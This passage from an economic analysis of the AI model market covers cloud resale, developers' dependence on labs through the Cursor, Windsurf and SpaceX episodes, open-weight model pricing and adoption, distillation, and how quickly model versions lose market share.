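Developers lost Claude Fable because of a government order, but companies can also withdraw a model or make it too expensive to use. Cloud providers have some of this power because many businesses buy models through them. Labs have more of it, and they now sell coding agents that compete with their customers' products.

### Why businesses buy models from a cloud provider

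A large company that wants Claude often buys it from Amazon instead of Anthropic, because it already has a contract with Amazon and its security team has approved Amazon's data centres. Buying from Anthropic would mean vetting and paying a new supplier.

Spending commitments can matter even more. Suppose a firm has promised to spend $1 million with Amazon this year in return for a discount, and is on course to spend only $800,000. If the contract counts Claude towards the total, the firm can use $200,000 of Claude at no extra cost, because it would owe Amazon that money anyway. A lab whose models Amazon doesn't sell would have to give them away to match that. Free cloud credits, which many startups hold, have the same effect.

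A lab that sells through a cloud gives up part of the price and some of its contact with the customer. After the cloud's cut of about 16% and the cost of serving the customer, Anthropic keeps roughly 69 cents of each dollar sold through a cloud, compared with 85 cents of each dollar sold directly. For each dollar of cloud sales, it loses 16 cents if the customer would have bought directly anyway and gains 69 cents if the customer is new. On these figures, selling through a cloud pays if at least 19% of the sales there are new business.

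More than 100,000 customers have used Claude through Bedrock, Amazon's service for AI models, according to TechRepublic's *AWS to Resell OpenAI Products After Microsoft Loses Exclusive License*. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how many of them would otherwise have bought access directly from Anthropic.

### Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI

OpenAI went without most cloud resale business for years. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, and the arrangement that followed tied OpenAI's products to Microsoft's cloud, Azure, as NeuronFeed recounts. OpenAI got money and computers on a scale that few companies could supply, and Microsoft became the only big cloud provider that could resell OpenAI's models. Developers could still buy from OpenAI directly.

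This exclusivity worked well for Microsoft. Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026) reports that Amazon lost cloud customers to Microsoft for three years because they wanted OpenAI's models. It worked less well for OpenAI, because Amazon responded by quickly signing up other labs. TechRepublic lists Anthropic among them. Amazon had invested in Anthropic and had no OpenAI models to offer, so it had strong reasons to promote Claude. Better models probably helped Anthropic more than Amazon's selling did, but sales through cloud providers still bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue.

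Microsoft gave up its exclusivity in stages. From October 2025 OpenAI could offer products such as ChatGPT through any cloud, while Azure kept its exclusive right to the API. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $35 billion of that subject to undisclosed conditions, according to Daily AI Bites. They also planned a service on Bedrock that would run agents and keep their memory between requests. Microsoft's remaining rights covered access in which each request stands alone, so a service with memory arguably fell outside them. Microsoft still had legal concerns about the deal, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI lands on AWS one day after Microsoft deal restructuring*.

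On 27 April 2026, Microsoft agreed to let OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud, with Azure as its "primary" partner (ChatAI, *OpenAI Can Now Serve AWS and Google Cloud*, 2026). The next day, Amazon began a limited preview of OpenAI's models, Codex and managed agents.

Microsoft still benefits from OpenAI's sales elsewhere. It owns 27% of the company, and according to NeuronFeed, OpenAI will keep paying it 20% of revenue until 2030, up to an undisclosed cap. If Amazon keeps 16 cents of each dollar, as it does with Claude, and Microsoft takes 20% of the rest, OpenAI receives about 67 cents, compared with 84 for Anthropic.

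Microsoft had meanwhile begun selling Claude, in November 2025. By late 2026 the three biggest clouds carried the leading closed models as follows.

| Lab | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, since April 2026 | Yes | Permitted since April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | No | No | Yes |

Google still uses Gemini to draw customers to its cloud, much as Microsoft once used GPT. That limits Gemini's reach among companies committed to Amazon or Microsoft, and may be one reason Google's share of enterprise API spending has fallen.

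Because each cloud offers several labs' models, a cloud provider has less power to decide which lab wins. But managed agents may give it more power over its customers. A company whose agents store their memory on Bedrock could find it easier to replace OpenAI's model with Claude than to leave Amazon.

### The hold-up problem

A developer who builds a product around one lab's model faces what economists call the hold-up problem. The developer has to invest first, and the lab can change its terms afterwards.

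Suppose a startup spends $2 million building a product that will bring in $5 million before it pays for the model. It expects the model to cost $2 million, which leaves a profit of $1 million. Once the product is built, the startup can't recover the $2 million it spent by shutting down, so it will keep operating at any model price below $5 million. If the lab charged $4 million, the startup would pay, because it would still have $1 million left after paying the lab. But counting what it spent on building the product, it would lose $1 million overall. A founder who expects this won't build the product, and the lab will lose a customer.

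A competing model limits how much a lab can raise its price. If a rival lab also charges $2 million and moving to it costs $500,000, the first lab can't charge more than $2.5 million. The startup then makes $500,000, so going ahead was worthwhile. Its protection depends on the cost of switching and on whether a good alternative exists.

A lab that doesn't raise its price can still ration access, for instance by allowing a customer fewer requests per minute when chips are scarce. It can also copy a customer's product. From billing records alone, a lab could see which kinds of software use the most tokens. Long contracts help protect customers from price increases, but it's hard to write one that covers models nobody has trained yet.

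### Cursor against Claude Code and Codex

Cursor, an AI code editor made by the startup Anysphere, was once among Anthropic's most important customers. Willison (2026), in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, cites an August 2025 report that Cursor and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, accounted for $1.2 billion of Anthropic's revenue, then $4 billion a year. By then Anthropic was also selling Claude Code, which did much the same job.

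The labs had a large cost advantage over tool makers that bought access to their models. Willison, a programmer, found that 30 days of his own use would have cost $1,199.79 for Claude Code and $980.37 for Codex at API prices. He was paying $100 a month for each. A tool maker buying Claude at the API price would have had to charge him 12 times as much as Anthropic did to break even.

According to Huxiu's *Codex500万用户福利被怼“作秀* (2026), a Chinese comparison of coding tools, 80% to 90% of users stay well under the entry plan's limits, while the heaviest 5% to 10% account for most of the computing load. As an illustration, ten subscribers might each pay $100, with one using $1,200 of tokens at API prices and the other nine using $40 each.

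| | Tool maker paying API prices | Lab paying its own costs |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription revenue | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost of tokens | $1,560 | $234 |
| Left over | −$560 | $766 |

The lab's column assumes that tokens cost the lab 15% of their list price. This is Anthropic's average cost of serving customers and is only a rough guide here. Big tool makers also negotiate discounts. In this example, a tool maker would need a 36% discount to break even.

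Cursor passed some of the cost on to its customers. In June 2025 it replaced the 500 monthly requests in its $20 plan with $20 of usage at API prices. A few weeks later it apologised and refunded customers who had run up unexpected charges.

The squeeze has since eased for business customers because the labs raised their own prices. Willison found that Anthropic had changed its enterprise plan to $20 per seat plus API prices for all usage, and that OpenAI matched Codex pricing to API prices in April 2026. A large company now pays a lab's listed token price whether it uses Claude Code or a tool that passes on the API price. The big discounts remain mostly in individual subscriptions.

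Cursor kept growing even while competing with its own suppliers. According to Sacra's *SpaceX Buys Cursor to Own Coding Stack*, its annualised revenue rose from about $100 million at the end of 2024 to an estimated $4 billion by May 2026. Ehsan (2026) reports in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build* that Cursor brought in $608 million between 14 August and 30 September 2026. That works out at about $4.6 billion a year, which supports Sacra's estimate. A good part of this revenue presumably went straight to the labs.

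Cursor responded by training its own models, called Composer. It built Composer 2 on an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, so it didn't have to start from scratch. Composer 2.5 runs on Cursor's own infrastructure, so requests to it incur no API fee, according to a thread on the company's user forum, *Bad request error when using cursor models with openai api key enabled*. By August 2026, OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to co-founder Michael Truell in Brandsit's *OpenAI cuts Cursor off from its models following its acquisition by SpaceX*.

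### How Windsurf lost Claude

In spring 2025, OpenAI was negotiating to buy Windsurf, a smaller competitor of Cursor, for about $3 billion. When Anthropic released Claude 4 that May, it gave Windsurf no direct access. The State of AI recounts that in June Anthropic also cut off most of Windsurf's supply of older Claude models, on less than five days' notice. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had wanted to pay for the full capacity. Windsurf found some Claude capacity through other suppliers and asked users to connect their own Anthropic accounts.

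Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it would be odd for the company to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to save it for customers it expected to keep.

Both reasons could be true, but later events suggest that ownership mattered more than the shortage. A lab that has sold all its capacity loses no revenue by dropping a customer, because another will buy the freed capacity. That doesn't explain why Anthropic chose Windsurf, though. OpenAI's deal collapsed in July. Google hired Mohan and some of the researchers, Cognition (which makes the coding agent Devin) bought the rest of the company, and Windsurf regained access to Claude almost at once. Anthropic is very unlikely to have solved its chip shortage in those few weeks.

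Anthropic has also cut off rival labs directly. That summer it revoked OpenAI's API access in a dispute over benchmarking, and in January 2026 it blocked engineers at Elon Musk's xAI from using Claude through Cursor. The State of AI reports that an xAI co-founder told staff to expect a loss of productivity. If coding agents speed up research as much as the labs believe, refusing to sell them to a rival slows that rival's work on its next model as well as on its products.

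### SpaceX's purchase of Cursor

One way to remedy hold-up is for the supplier and customer to merge. In April 2026 SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, announced that it could either buy Cursor for $60 billion or pay $10 billion to work with it. WTOP (2026) reports that SpaceX chose to buy Cursor and valued its "distribution to expert software engineers". Cursor gained computing power from the sale. When it announced on 14 August that the sale was complete, it promised customers more capable models at lower cost, trained on what it called the largest fleet of AI chips in the world (Cursor, 2026).

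The purchase solved one supply problem but created another, because OpenAI gave notice on 28 August that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November and would not provide new models, including its forthcoming Astra, in the meantime. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI says it acted out of distrust, because Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it and Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel only for a limited time after a change of ownership. That limit was probably 90 days, since 12 November was exactly 90 days after the sale closed.

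Truell objected that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to Gear Live (2026). OpenAI also had a commercial motive, since Codex competes with Cursor and now with SpaceX, but its conduct fits the contractual explanation fairly well. It gave far more notice than Windsurf got, and it told developers how to keep using its models inside Cursor through their own API keys, the Codex extension, or an account with Amazon or Microsoft. Those developers would deal with OpenAI or a cloud provider under terms that SpaceX hadn't signed.

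These routes are limited substitutes. According to OpenAI's guidance, a developer's own API key works for chat and agents in Cursor's desktop app, but not for autocomplete, automatic model selection, cloud agents or the command-line version. The developer also pays OpenAI for tokens on top of the Cursor subscription.

Anthropic supported Cursor, the opposite of what it had done to Windsurf. Within hours of OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor, according to Shah and Kalia's *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Anthropic had a good reason to stay on friendly terms with SpaceX, from which it rents computers for $1.25 billion a month under agreements that run to May 2029, a figure Willison found in SpaceX's share prospectus. The market research firm IDC (2026) thinks the value of that computing power may explain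 Anthropic's support for Cursor. SpaceX supplies Anthropic's chips and Anthropic supplies Cursor's models, so either could hurt the other badly, which may make both of them more reliable suppliers.

OpenAI's deadline passed without a cutoff. AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended access with no end date, though SpaceX hasn't confirmed this. On 30 November SpaceX renamed the editor Grok Build. *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) notes that it kept the harness that made Cursor popular. It also still offers models from Anthropic and Google, but developers who chose Cursor because no lab owned it now use a lab's product. IDC says OpenAI's threat gives SpaceX a stronger reason to make Grok good enough to replace other labs' models.

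### Claude subscriptions in outside tools

The gap between subscription and API prices also gave individual programmers an incentive to use their subscriptions with outside tools. A Claude subscriber could sign in to an independent harness such as OpenCode, which sent requests to Anthropic as if they came from Claude Code, and use it at Anthropic's subsidised subscription price.

Anthropic began blocking this in January 2026. On 4 April it stopped letting subscriptions cover any outside harness, including OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that can run continuously. Subscribers could still use these tools with Claude but had to pay separately. In May it moved this usage to the separate credit meter that some subscribers complained about.

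Anthropic gave technical and financial reasons. Outside tools didn't send back the diagnostic data that Claude Code sends, so its engineers struggled to work out why a user had hit a limit. The tools also used cached prompts less efficiently, which made the same work more expensive. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said that Anthropic hadn't designed subscriptions for the way people used these tools.

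In the ten-subscriber example, a flat price works because nine people use only $40 of tokens each. If three of them install agents that run overnight and their usage rises to $1,200 each, total usage rises from $1,560 to $5,040 at API prices. The lab's cost rises from $234 to $756, and most of its margin disappears.

Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, accused Anthropic of copying popular features into its own closed tool and then shutting out open-source ones. He had joined OpenAI in February, and OpenAI was then letting subscribers use Codex through OpenCode, so he was not a neutral critic. His complaint still has some merit, because weekly limits already capped what any subscriber could cost Anthropic. The company could have lowered those limits for everyone, but it chose a rule that made Claude Code the cheapest way to use Claude.

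The cost explanation seems stronger, because Anthropic ended up charging for outside use instead of forbidding it. A company that mainly wanted to eliminate rival harnesses would not have left them with full access through the API. Either way, rival harnesses have to persuade programmers to pay more for the same model.

### When labs buy developer tools

Labs have also bought tools that developers depend on. In December 2025 Anthropic acquired Bun, a program for running JavaScript, which Claude Code relies on. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy Astral, whose tools a large share of Python developers use to install packages and check code. Cursor also acquired Graphite, which makes code-review software, in December 2025 and Firetiger the day before its own sale to SpaceX closed, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*.

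Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* forecasts that Anthropic could use money from its share sale to buy partner companies, build Claude into their products and block other models. This strategy would work poorly with Bun or Astral's tools, because both are open source. If Anthropic made Bun work badly with Codex, other programmers could copy the code and maintain their own version, which they could not do with a closed product like Cursor.

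OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo, also announced in March 2026, could affect how easily developers can compare models. Developers use Promptfoo to run the same tests on several labs' models. It is open source too, so OpenAI couldn't easily rig it, but OpenAI can decide which features its staff work on. If OpenAI were losing customers, it would have little reason to improve a tool that makes leaving easier.

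### Why a lab might hold back

A lab that treats one developer badly may worry the others. Suppose cutting off a rival coding tool would bring a lab an extra $50 million a year in subscriptions, and the lab earns $2 billion a year from other developers. The lab would lose revenue overall if those developers moved more than 2.5% of that business elsewhere. Developers who stay for now can also hurt the lab by making their products work with a second model, which lets them bargain harder from then on.

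After OpenAI's notice to Cursor, Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, urged programmers to keep their prompts, tests and memory in a form they could still use if they lost any one supplier. Forrester advises companies to resist long contracts and consider several models.

Evidence is mixed on whether fear of such reactions restrains labs. By Menlo Ventures' estimates, Anthropic's share of the API market continued to grow after it cut off Windsurf, so it kept its lead despite any alarm this caused. Perhaps developers cared more about having the best model than about the risk of losing access. Many of them may also have added a second supplier while spending more on Claude, which would not be visible in market shares.

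The incentive for restraint is probably getting weaker as well. Willison argues that API revenue matters less to both labs now that they sell coding agents directly to enterprises. A lab that sells most of its tokens through its own agent has less to lose by restricting tool makers than one that earned 30% of its revenue from two of them. A shortage of computing power also weakens the incentive, since the lab can resell whatever capacity it takes away. Restraint is most likely when a lab has spare chips, faces a close rival and still depends on other companies' products for its sales.

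### What competition authorities have found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In a January 2025 report, FTC staff found that the cloud companies had obtained shares of revenue, some rights over the labs' decisions, and access to sensitive business information. The labs had agreed to spend much of the investment on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for labs to switch cloud providers and for other developers to get computing power, but they did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

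Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the same partnerships as possible mergers and took none of them further. It decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained control. In July 2025 it concluded that competition in the cloud market was not working well and recommended a further investigation of Amazon and Microsoft. The European Commission opened inquiries that November into whether the two companies' cloud services should face the EU's rules for digital "gatekeepers".

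The clearest regulatory action over access concerns WhatsApp, a case in which the labs themselves depended on another company's platform. Starting in January 2026, Meta barred general-purpose chatbots from WhatsApp's interface for businesses while keeping its own assistant in the app. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the policy there, and the European Commission sent the company formal objections in February. Meta then offered to readmit rival chatbots in Europe for a fee.

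Private lawsuits have challenged exclusive deals. In August 2025 xAI sued Apple and OpenAI, alleging that they had shut out competitors by making ChatGPT the only chatbot built into the iPhone. A judge in Texas let the case proceed that autumn. In October a group of ChatGPT subscribers sued Microsoft, arguing that its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power had restricted supply and kept prices high.

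A tool maker in Windsurf's position would have a weak antitrust case. American law generally lets a company choose its customers, even when they are rivals. The best-known exception concerned a dominant ski operator in Aspen that gave up profitable sales by ending a joint ticket with its smaller neighbour. OpenAI's plan to end a profitable relationship of nearly four years with Cursor is a little like the Aspen case, but OpenAI doesn't dominate the market for models. Under European law, the outcome usually depends on whether the customer could manage without the supplier, and Cursor plainly could if OpenAI's models handled 5% of its traffic.

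Merger law gives authorities more scope because they can act before anyone loses access. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor nevertheless closed about two months after SpaceX confirmed it. SpaceX was then a minor seller of models to developers, so it had little to gain by keeping competing models out of Cursor. If Anthropic or OpenAI tried to buy a similar editor, regulators would have much more reason to worry that the buyer would exclude competing models.

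## Open-weight models and falling prices

A tool maker that loses access to Claude can turn to an open-weight model, because no lab can take the weights back once they are public. Cursor protected itself this way with Composer 2.

Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for models whose makers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Developers can run and adapt such models but can't rebuild them from scratch.

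### Many sellers of one model

Any company with enough suitable chips can download an open-weight model and sell access to it. Demirer and colleagues found that in late 2025, 14 open models had at least ten hosts each, while most closed models had only one. The number of hosts on OpenRouter grew from 78 to 131 over the following year, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026*.

Suppose an open-weight model costs 20 cents per million tokens to run. A host that charges 50 cents loses customers to one that charges 40, and hosts keep undercutting each other until the price barely covers computing and a modest profit. That price leaves nothing for training, but a host that didn't train the model has no training costs to recover. A closed lab can charge far more than its running costs until a rival's model is good enough to draw its customers away.

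Actual prices only partly fit this. Closed models mostly stay at their launch price. Demirer and colleagues found that open models, weighted by use, changed price in 10.5% of the weeks observed, compared with 0.9% for closed models. But hosts of the same open model often charged very different prices, which is odd if they are selling the same product.

The same open-weight model can perform differently depending on which company hosts it, according to *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). The study used late-2025 records from AI Ping, a mostly Chinese service that routes requests among hosts. A model could be fast at one host and slow at another, and some hosts accepted much shorter documents than others. Slow responses made up less than 0.3% of responses at some hosts and nearly 5% at others. Some hosts reported failed requests as successes and returned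 nothing, so a help-desk program might show a blank summary without any warning. Hosts can also compress a model's weights to save computing, which may change its answers. Li and colleagues didn't test whether the answers were equally good across hosts.

Most list prices on AI Ping, unlike those on OpenRouter, stayed within 5% of the model maker's own. But choosing a host for each request cut the cost of using Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to 37.8% below the official price. Several of the researchers work for AI Ping, which has an interest in showing that routing saves money.

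### Why a company gives weights away

If competition among hosts leaves nothing to pay for training, publishing the weights looks unprofitable for the company that trained the model. The easiest motive to understand is that the company sells something else. Nvidia sells chips, Amazon and Alibaba rent out computers, and all three publish open-weight models. Computing and models are complements, so a lower price for one raises demand for the other, as with printers and ink.

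Giving away a model doesn't automatically pay off for the companies that supply the computing, though. Suppose an open model does for 10 cents what would cost $1 on Claude, and its host spends 8 of those cents on computing. Anthropic would spend about 15 cents on computing for the same work, so the suppliers gain only if lower prices lead customers to run nearly twice as much. Nvidia seems willing to bet that they will. Its Nemotron 3 Ultra, which was free to use, ranked ninth by tokens in OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for early December 2026.

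Reputation matters more for a little-known lab. A developer who wouldn't sign a contract with an unknown company may try its model through a familiar host. Outside hosting is especially useful to Chinese labs, because an American firm that won't send its data to China can run a Chinese model on servers in the US. Outside hosts also supply the chips to run the models, which are scarce in China because of US export controls.

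A company may also publish weights to weaken a rival. A company with few API customers gives up little revenue by doing so, while a market leader with many customers may have to cut its prices. This motive is hard to prove, because a company that only wanted attention would also publish its weights.

Governments have their own reasons to support open models, such as reducing dependence on foreign suppliers. China encourages its labs to publish, and seven of the ten most used open-weight developers on OpenRouter are Chinese companies, according to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the platform's data. Those seven supply 83% of open-weight tokens on the platform. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. Washington debated a ban in summer 2026 but decided against it, according to Mozilla.

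### How far prices have fallen

Demirer and colleagues estimate that at the end of 2025, open models cost about 87% less than closed models with the same score on a general index of intelligence. Their estimates ranged from 85% to 91%, depending on which other features they adjusted for.

The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen even more. The lowest price for a GPT-4-class model fell about a thousandfold in two years. Yet the average price developers paid per token hardly changed during 2025, because they kept moving to better models.

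Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorts 62 milestone prices into three tiers. Prices halved about every 1.1 years among cheap models and every 1.55 years in the middle tier, but flagships showed no clear trend. The flagship result is partly due to Du's definition, which counts a model as a flagship only if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens. If a lab cut the price of its next top model to $4, Du would count that model in the middle tier.

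Du finds that price competition intensified in May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o at $5, down from $30 for the original GPT-4, and DeepSeek-V2 came out at 14 cents. The date is plausible, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because Du searched for the date with the strongest break and then applied a test designed for a date chosen in advance.

Theory roughly predicts falling prices for models below the top tier. *How should AI be priced?* (2026), from the Toulouse School of Economics, models a market in which customers who value AI least move to cheap open models and those who value it most stay with the closed lab. The lab's best response is to cut prices for the customers in between, who are the most tempted to leave.

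In 2026 the average price paid on OpenRouter fell by 84%, from 88 cents per million tokens in early January to 14 cents in late November. By OpenRouter's breakdown, as 凤凰网 reports it, most of the fall came from cached prompts (33%), the move to open-weight models (28%) and a larger share of cheap input tokens (16%), rather than from labs cutting their prices. New models that launched at lower prices account for only about 3%.

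### How much developers use open models

Open models cost nearly 90% less than closed ones in 2025, but they did not win most of the market. Demirer and colleagues say in their introduction that the open share of OpenRouter's tokens stayed below 30%, but in their detailed results it rose from 25% in January to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December as developers took up xAI's closed Grok Code Fast 1.

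By OpenRouter's own count, open-weight models' share of tokens on its service rose from 31% in the first week of December 2025 to 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Their share also reached 56% in August 2026 on a competing service run by Vercel, according to *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (Kitson, 2026).

Closed models still received nearly three quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter. If they handled 22% of the tokens, each of their tokens brought in, on average, about ten times as much as a token from an open model. The open models' share of tokens depends heavily on one product. In the week to 7 December, two versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash handled 62% of the tokens that went to the ten most used models.

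OpenRouter attributes the change to agents. In early 2026 only a few labs had models that could work reliably over many steps, and open models caught up during the year. Agents also make price matter more. The average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, about 24 times as many as a request from an account that behaved like a person. At $1 per million tokens, a job with 100 such requests costs $8.62. At 12 cents, the average that agent accounts paid in November, it costs $1.03.

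### A lag of about three months

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored as high on a combined benchmark index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, since Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score in early September. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

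The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. The lag at release followed no steady trend among earlier open models. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 days for Kimi K3.

A general index can also hide large differences between fields. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Labs may also have reached the same scores much earlier with models they hadn't released, so Raschka's figure describes only the models developers can buy.

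### Why the cheaper model often loses

One explanation for the gap between price and use is that benchmarks miss differences in quality. A small difference in reliability can outweigh a large difference in price. Suppose a closed model does a job for $1 and fails 5% of the time, while an open one costs 10 cents and fails 10% of the time. If each failure takes $20 of a programmer's time to fix, the closed model costs $2 per job on average and the open one $2.10. If a failure costs only $10 to fix, the open model is cheaper, at $1.10 against $1.50.

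The events of 2026 support this explanation. Worries about brand, support and security probably didn't change much in a year, but open models became much better at working as agents, and their share of tokens more than doubled. Aubakirova and colleagues noticed in 2025 that some models priced at a few cents per million tokens got very little use, so a low price wasn't enough by itself.

The discount is also smaller for the best open models. Willison (2026) quotes a test in which Kimi K3 cost 94 cents per task, compared with $1.04 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer would save only about 10% by switching, which might not justify the work.

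By Menlo Ventures' estimate, open models have a far smaller share of enterprise use than of OpenRouter's traffic, although both groups of customers can choose from the same models. Some of the difference must come from the kind of work they do, but support and security probably also matter more to large companies. A bank needs someone to call when a model fails, and its security team may reject a Chinese model wherever it runs.

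Researchers could use Ergo to test how much a model's origin matters. If companies avoid open models mainly because so many are Chinese, they should adopt Ergo faster than Kimi, even though Ergo scores lower. Researchers would have to account for Amazon's sales force and its customers' spending commitments, which would help Ergo regardless of its origin.

### What a price cut does to demand

Estimates of how strongly developers respond to price differ by a factor of about 20. Economists measure the response as an elasticity, the percentage change in use that goes with a 1% change in price.

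| What the estimate compares | Extra use when the price is 1% lower |
|---|---|
| Different models (Aubakirova and colleagues) | 0.05% to 0.07% |
| All hosts' offers of open models, whatever the model (Demirer and colleagues) | 0.55% |
| Hosts of the same model (Demirer and colleagues) | 1.08% to 1.11% |

At an elasticity of 1.11, a 10% price cut raises use by about 12% and the seller's revenue by about 1%. At 0.06, the same cut raises use by 0.6% and lowers revenue by 9.5%.

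Aubakirova and colleagues compared different models, and better models usually cost more. If Claude costs ten times as much as a weak open model and gets just as much use, price will appear not to matter in a chart of price against use, even though Claude could lose many customers if Anthropic raised its price. When Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only hosts of the same model, their estimate of how much price affects use roughly doubled.

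Their higher figure measures a narrower effect. When one host cuts its price, much of its extra traffic may come from other hosts of the same model, so total use of AI rises much less. OpenRouter's software also chooses the host for many requests, partly by price, so some of the measured response may come from the software rather than from customers. Both effects should raise the elasticity, which makes 1.1 surprisingly low. If customers cared only about price, nearly all of them would buy an identical product from the cheapest seller, so they probably also care about the differences in speed and reliability that Li and colleagues measured.

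An elasticity calculated from OpenRouter's totals for 2026 would be misleading. Paid tokens grew 52-fold while the average price fell 84%, which gives an elasticity of about 2. But the spread of agents raised the token count, and their cached text lowered the average price. Both changes could happen without anyone responding to a price cut. A lab could get a much better estimate by giving a random half of its customers a discount on one model for several months.

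### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and collects its answers. The developer then removes the bad answers and trains a weaker model, called the student, to produce the remaining ones. In January 2025 DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with R1, to improve smaller models from Alibaba and Meta.

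The answers can be cheap compared with the research behind them. A million answers of 2,000 tokens each, at $15 per million output tokens, would cost $30,000. The student model's developer still has to pay for training, but doesn't have to discover how to make a model produce such good answers.

Open-weight models can shorten the time during which a leading lab can charge a high price. Suppose a lab earns $500 million a month above its running costs, but only until cheap equivalents appear. If they appear after three months instead of six, the lab earns $1.5 billion from its lead instead of $3 billion.

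OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing ones, but a customer distilling a model can look much like any other heavy user. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. It is unclear how much of the open labs' progress comes from distillation. A lag of a few months would be expected whether they copied each new model or worked out the same methods slightly later. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* credits the Kimi K3 model to Moonshot's work on data, algorithms, tools and training environments, with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI.

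A student model trained on a teacher model's answers learns mainly from the questions its developer thought to ask, and it is unlikely to outperform the teacher without another source of improvement.

### The race among derivative models

Speed also seems to matter among people who adapt open models, often without charging for the result. Developers share models on the website Hugging Face, where a popular release attracts many derivatives, versions that others have trained further or modified. In *Racing to Release*, Liu, Kang and Yang (2026) studied 66,935 derivatives of models released in 2024, all published within a year of the original.

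Later derivatives received fewer likes, even after the researchers adjusted for downloads. A delay of 100 days was associated with about 10% fewer likes. Crowding was associated with a smaller drop. When twice as many derivatives of the same model appeared in a week, each received about 5% fewer likes.

Liu and colleagues interpret this as a reward for releasing early, but their data may exaggerate the effect. They counted likes on a single day in February 2026, so a derivative released 100 days later than another had 100 fewer days to collect them. Adjusting for downloads only partly corrects this. Likes are also a poor measure of quality, so the study can't show whether developers who hurried published worse models. A fairer comparison would count each model's likes over its first 90 days and run the same benchmarks on early and late derivatives. Hugging Face provides only running totals,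 so researchers would have to record the likes as they came in.

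## Why labs release new models so often

A closed model competes with better closed models that other labs release in the same months, as well as with open models, while a version already on sale stays the same. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, by the economists Zhang, Zhang and Xu, measures how quickly a version loses its place in the market. They reconstructed weekly OpenRouter sales for 358 model versions from February 2024 to October 2026, largely from archived copies of OpenRouter's web pages.

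### How fast a version loses its share

Zhang and colleagues find that the median frontier version loses half of its revenue share within 12 weeks, three quarters within 20 weeks and about 96% within a year. They measure these losses from four weeks after launch, when developers have had some time to adopt the version. They count a version as "frontier" if it was among the most capable tenth of versions on sale when it launched.

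A version's share falls by an average of 0.07 log points a week, so it loses nearly 7% of its remaining share each week.

A version has to earn back its development cost quickly. If 60% of its revenue remains after the cost of serving customers, then within a month of launch it needs to be selling at an annual rate of about 2.6 to 3.1 times its development cost. For a version that cost $500 million to develop, that is roughly $1.3 billion to $1.6 billion a year. Labs typically announce a version's shutdown 11 months after release, when it has earned 88% of its lifetime revenue on OpenRouter.

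A model version's revenue can stay nearly steady while its market share falls sharply, because the market is growing. OpenRouter's paid sales grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year. Among versions still on sale after a year, median revenue was only 8% lower than at four weeks. But OpenRouter grew faster than the big labs did, and if it had grown at their rate, the fall in revenue would have been 67% to 78%.

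Claude Code appears to have lost share to Codex in summer 2026 even as its sales grew. Huxiu's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) cites estimates from the data firm TickerTrends that Claude Code's annualized revenue rose 6% in five weeks, to $15.1 billion. Over the same weeks, that revenue went from 2.4 times Codex's to 1.7 times, so Claude Code's share of the two products' combined revenue fell from about 71% to 63%. The Codex figure is shaky because TickerTrends simply assumed that Codex brings in 45% of OpenAI's business revenue.

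These rates describe OpenRouter's customers, who can leave unusually easily. A lab that sells mainly to large companies probably has more time.

### Who takes the lost share

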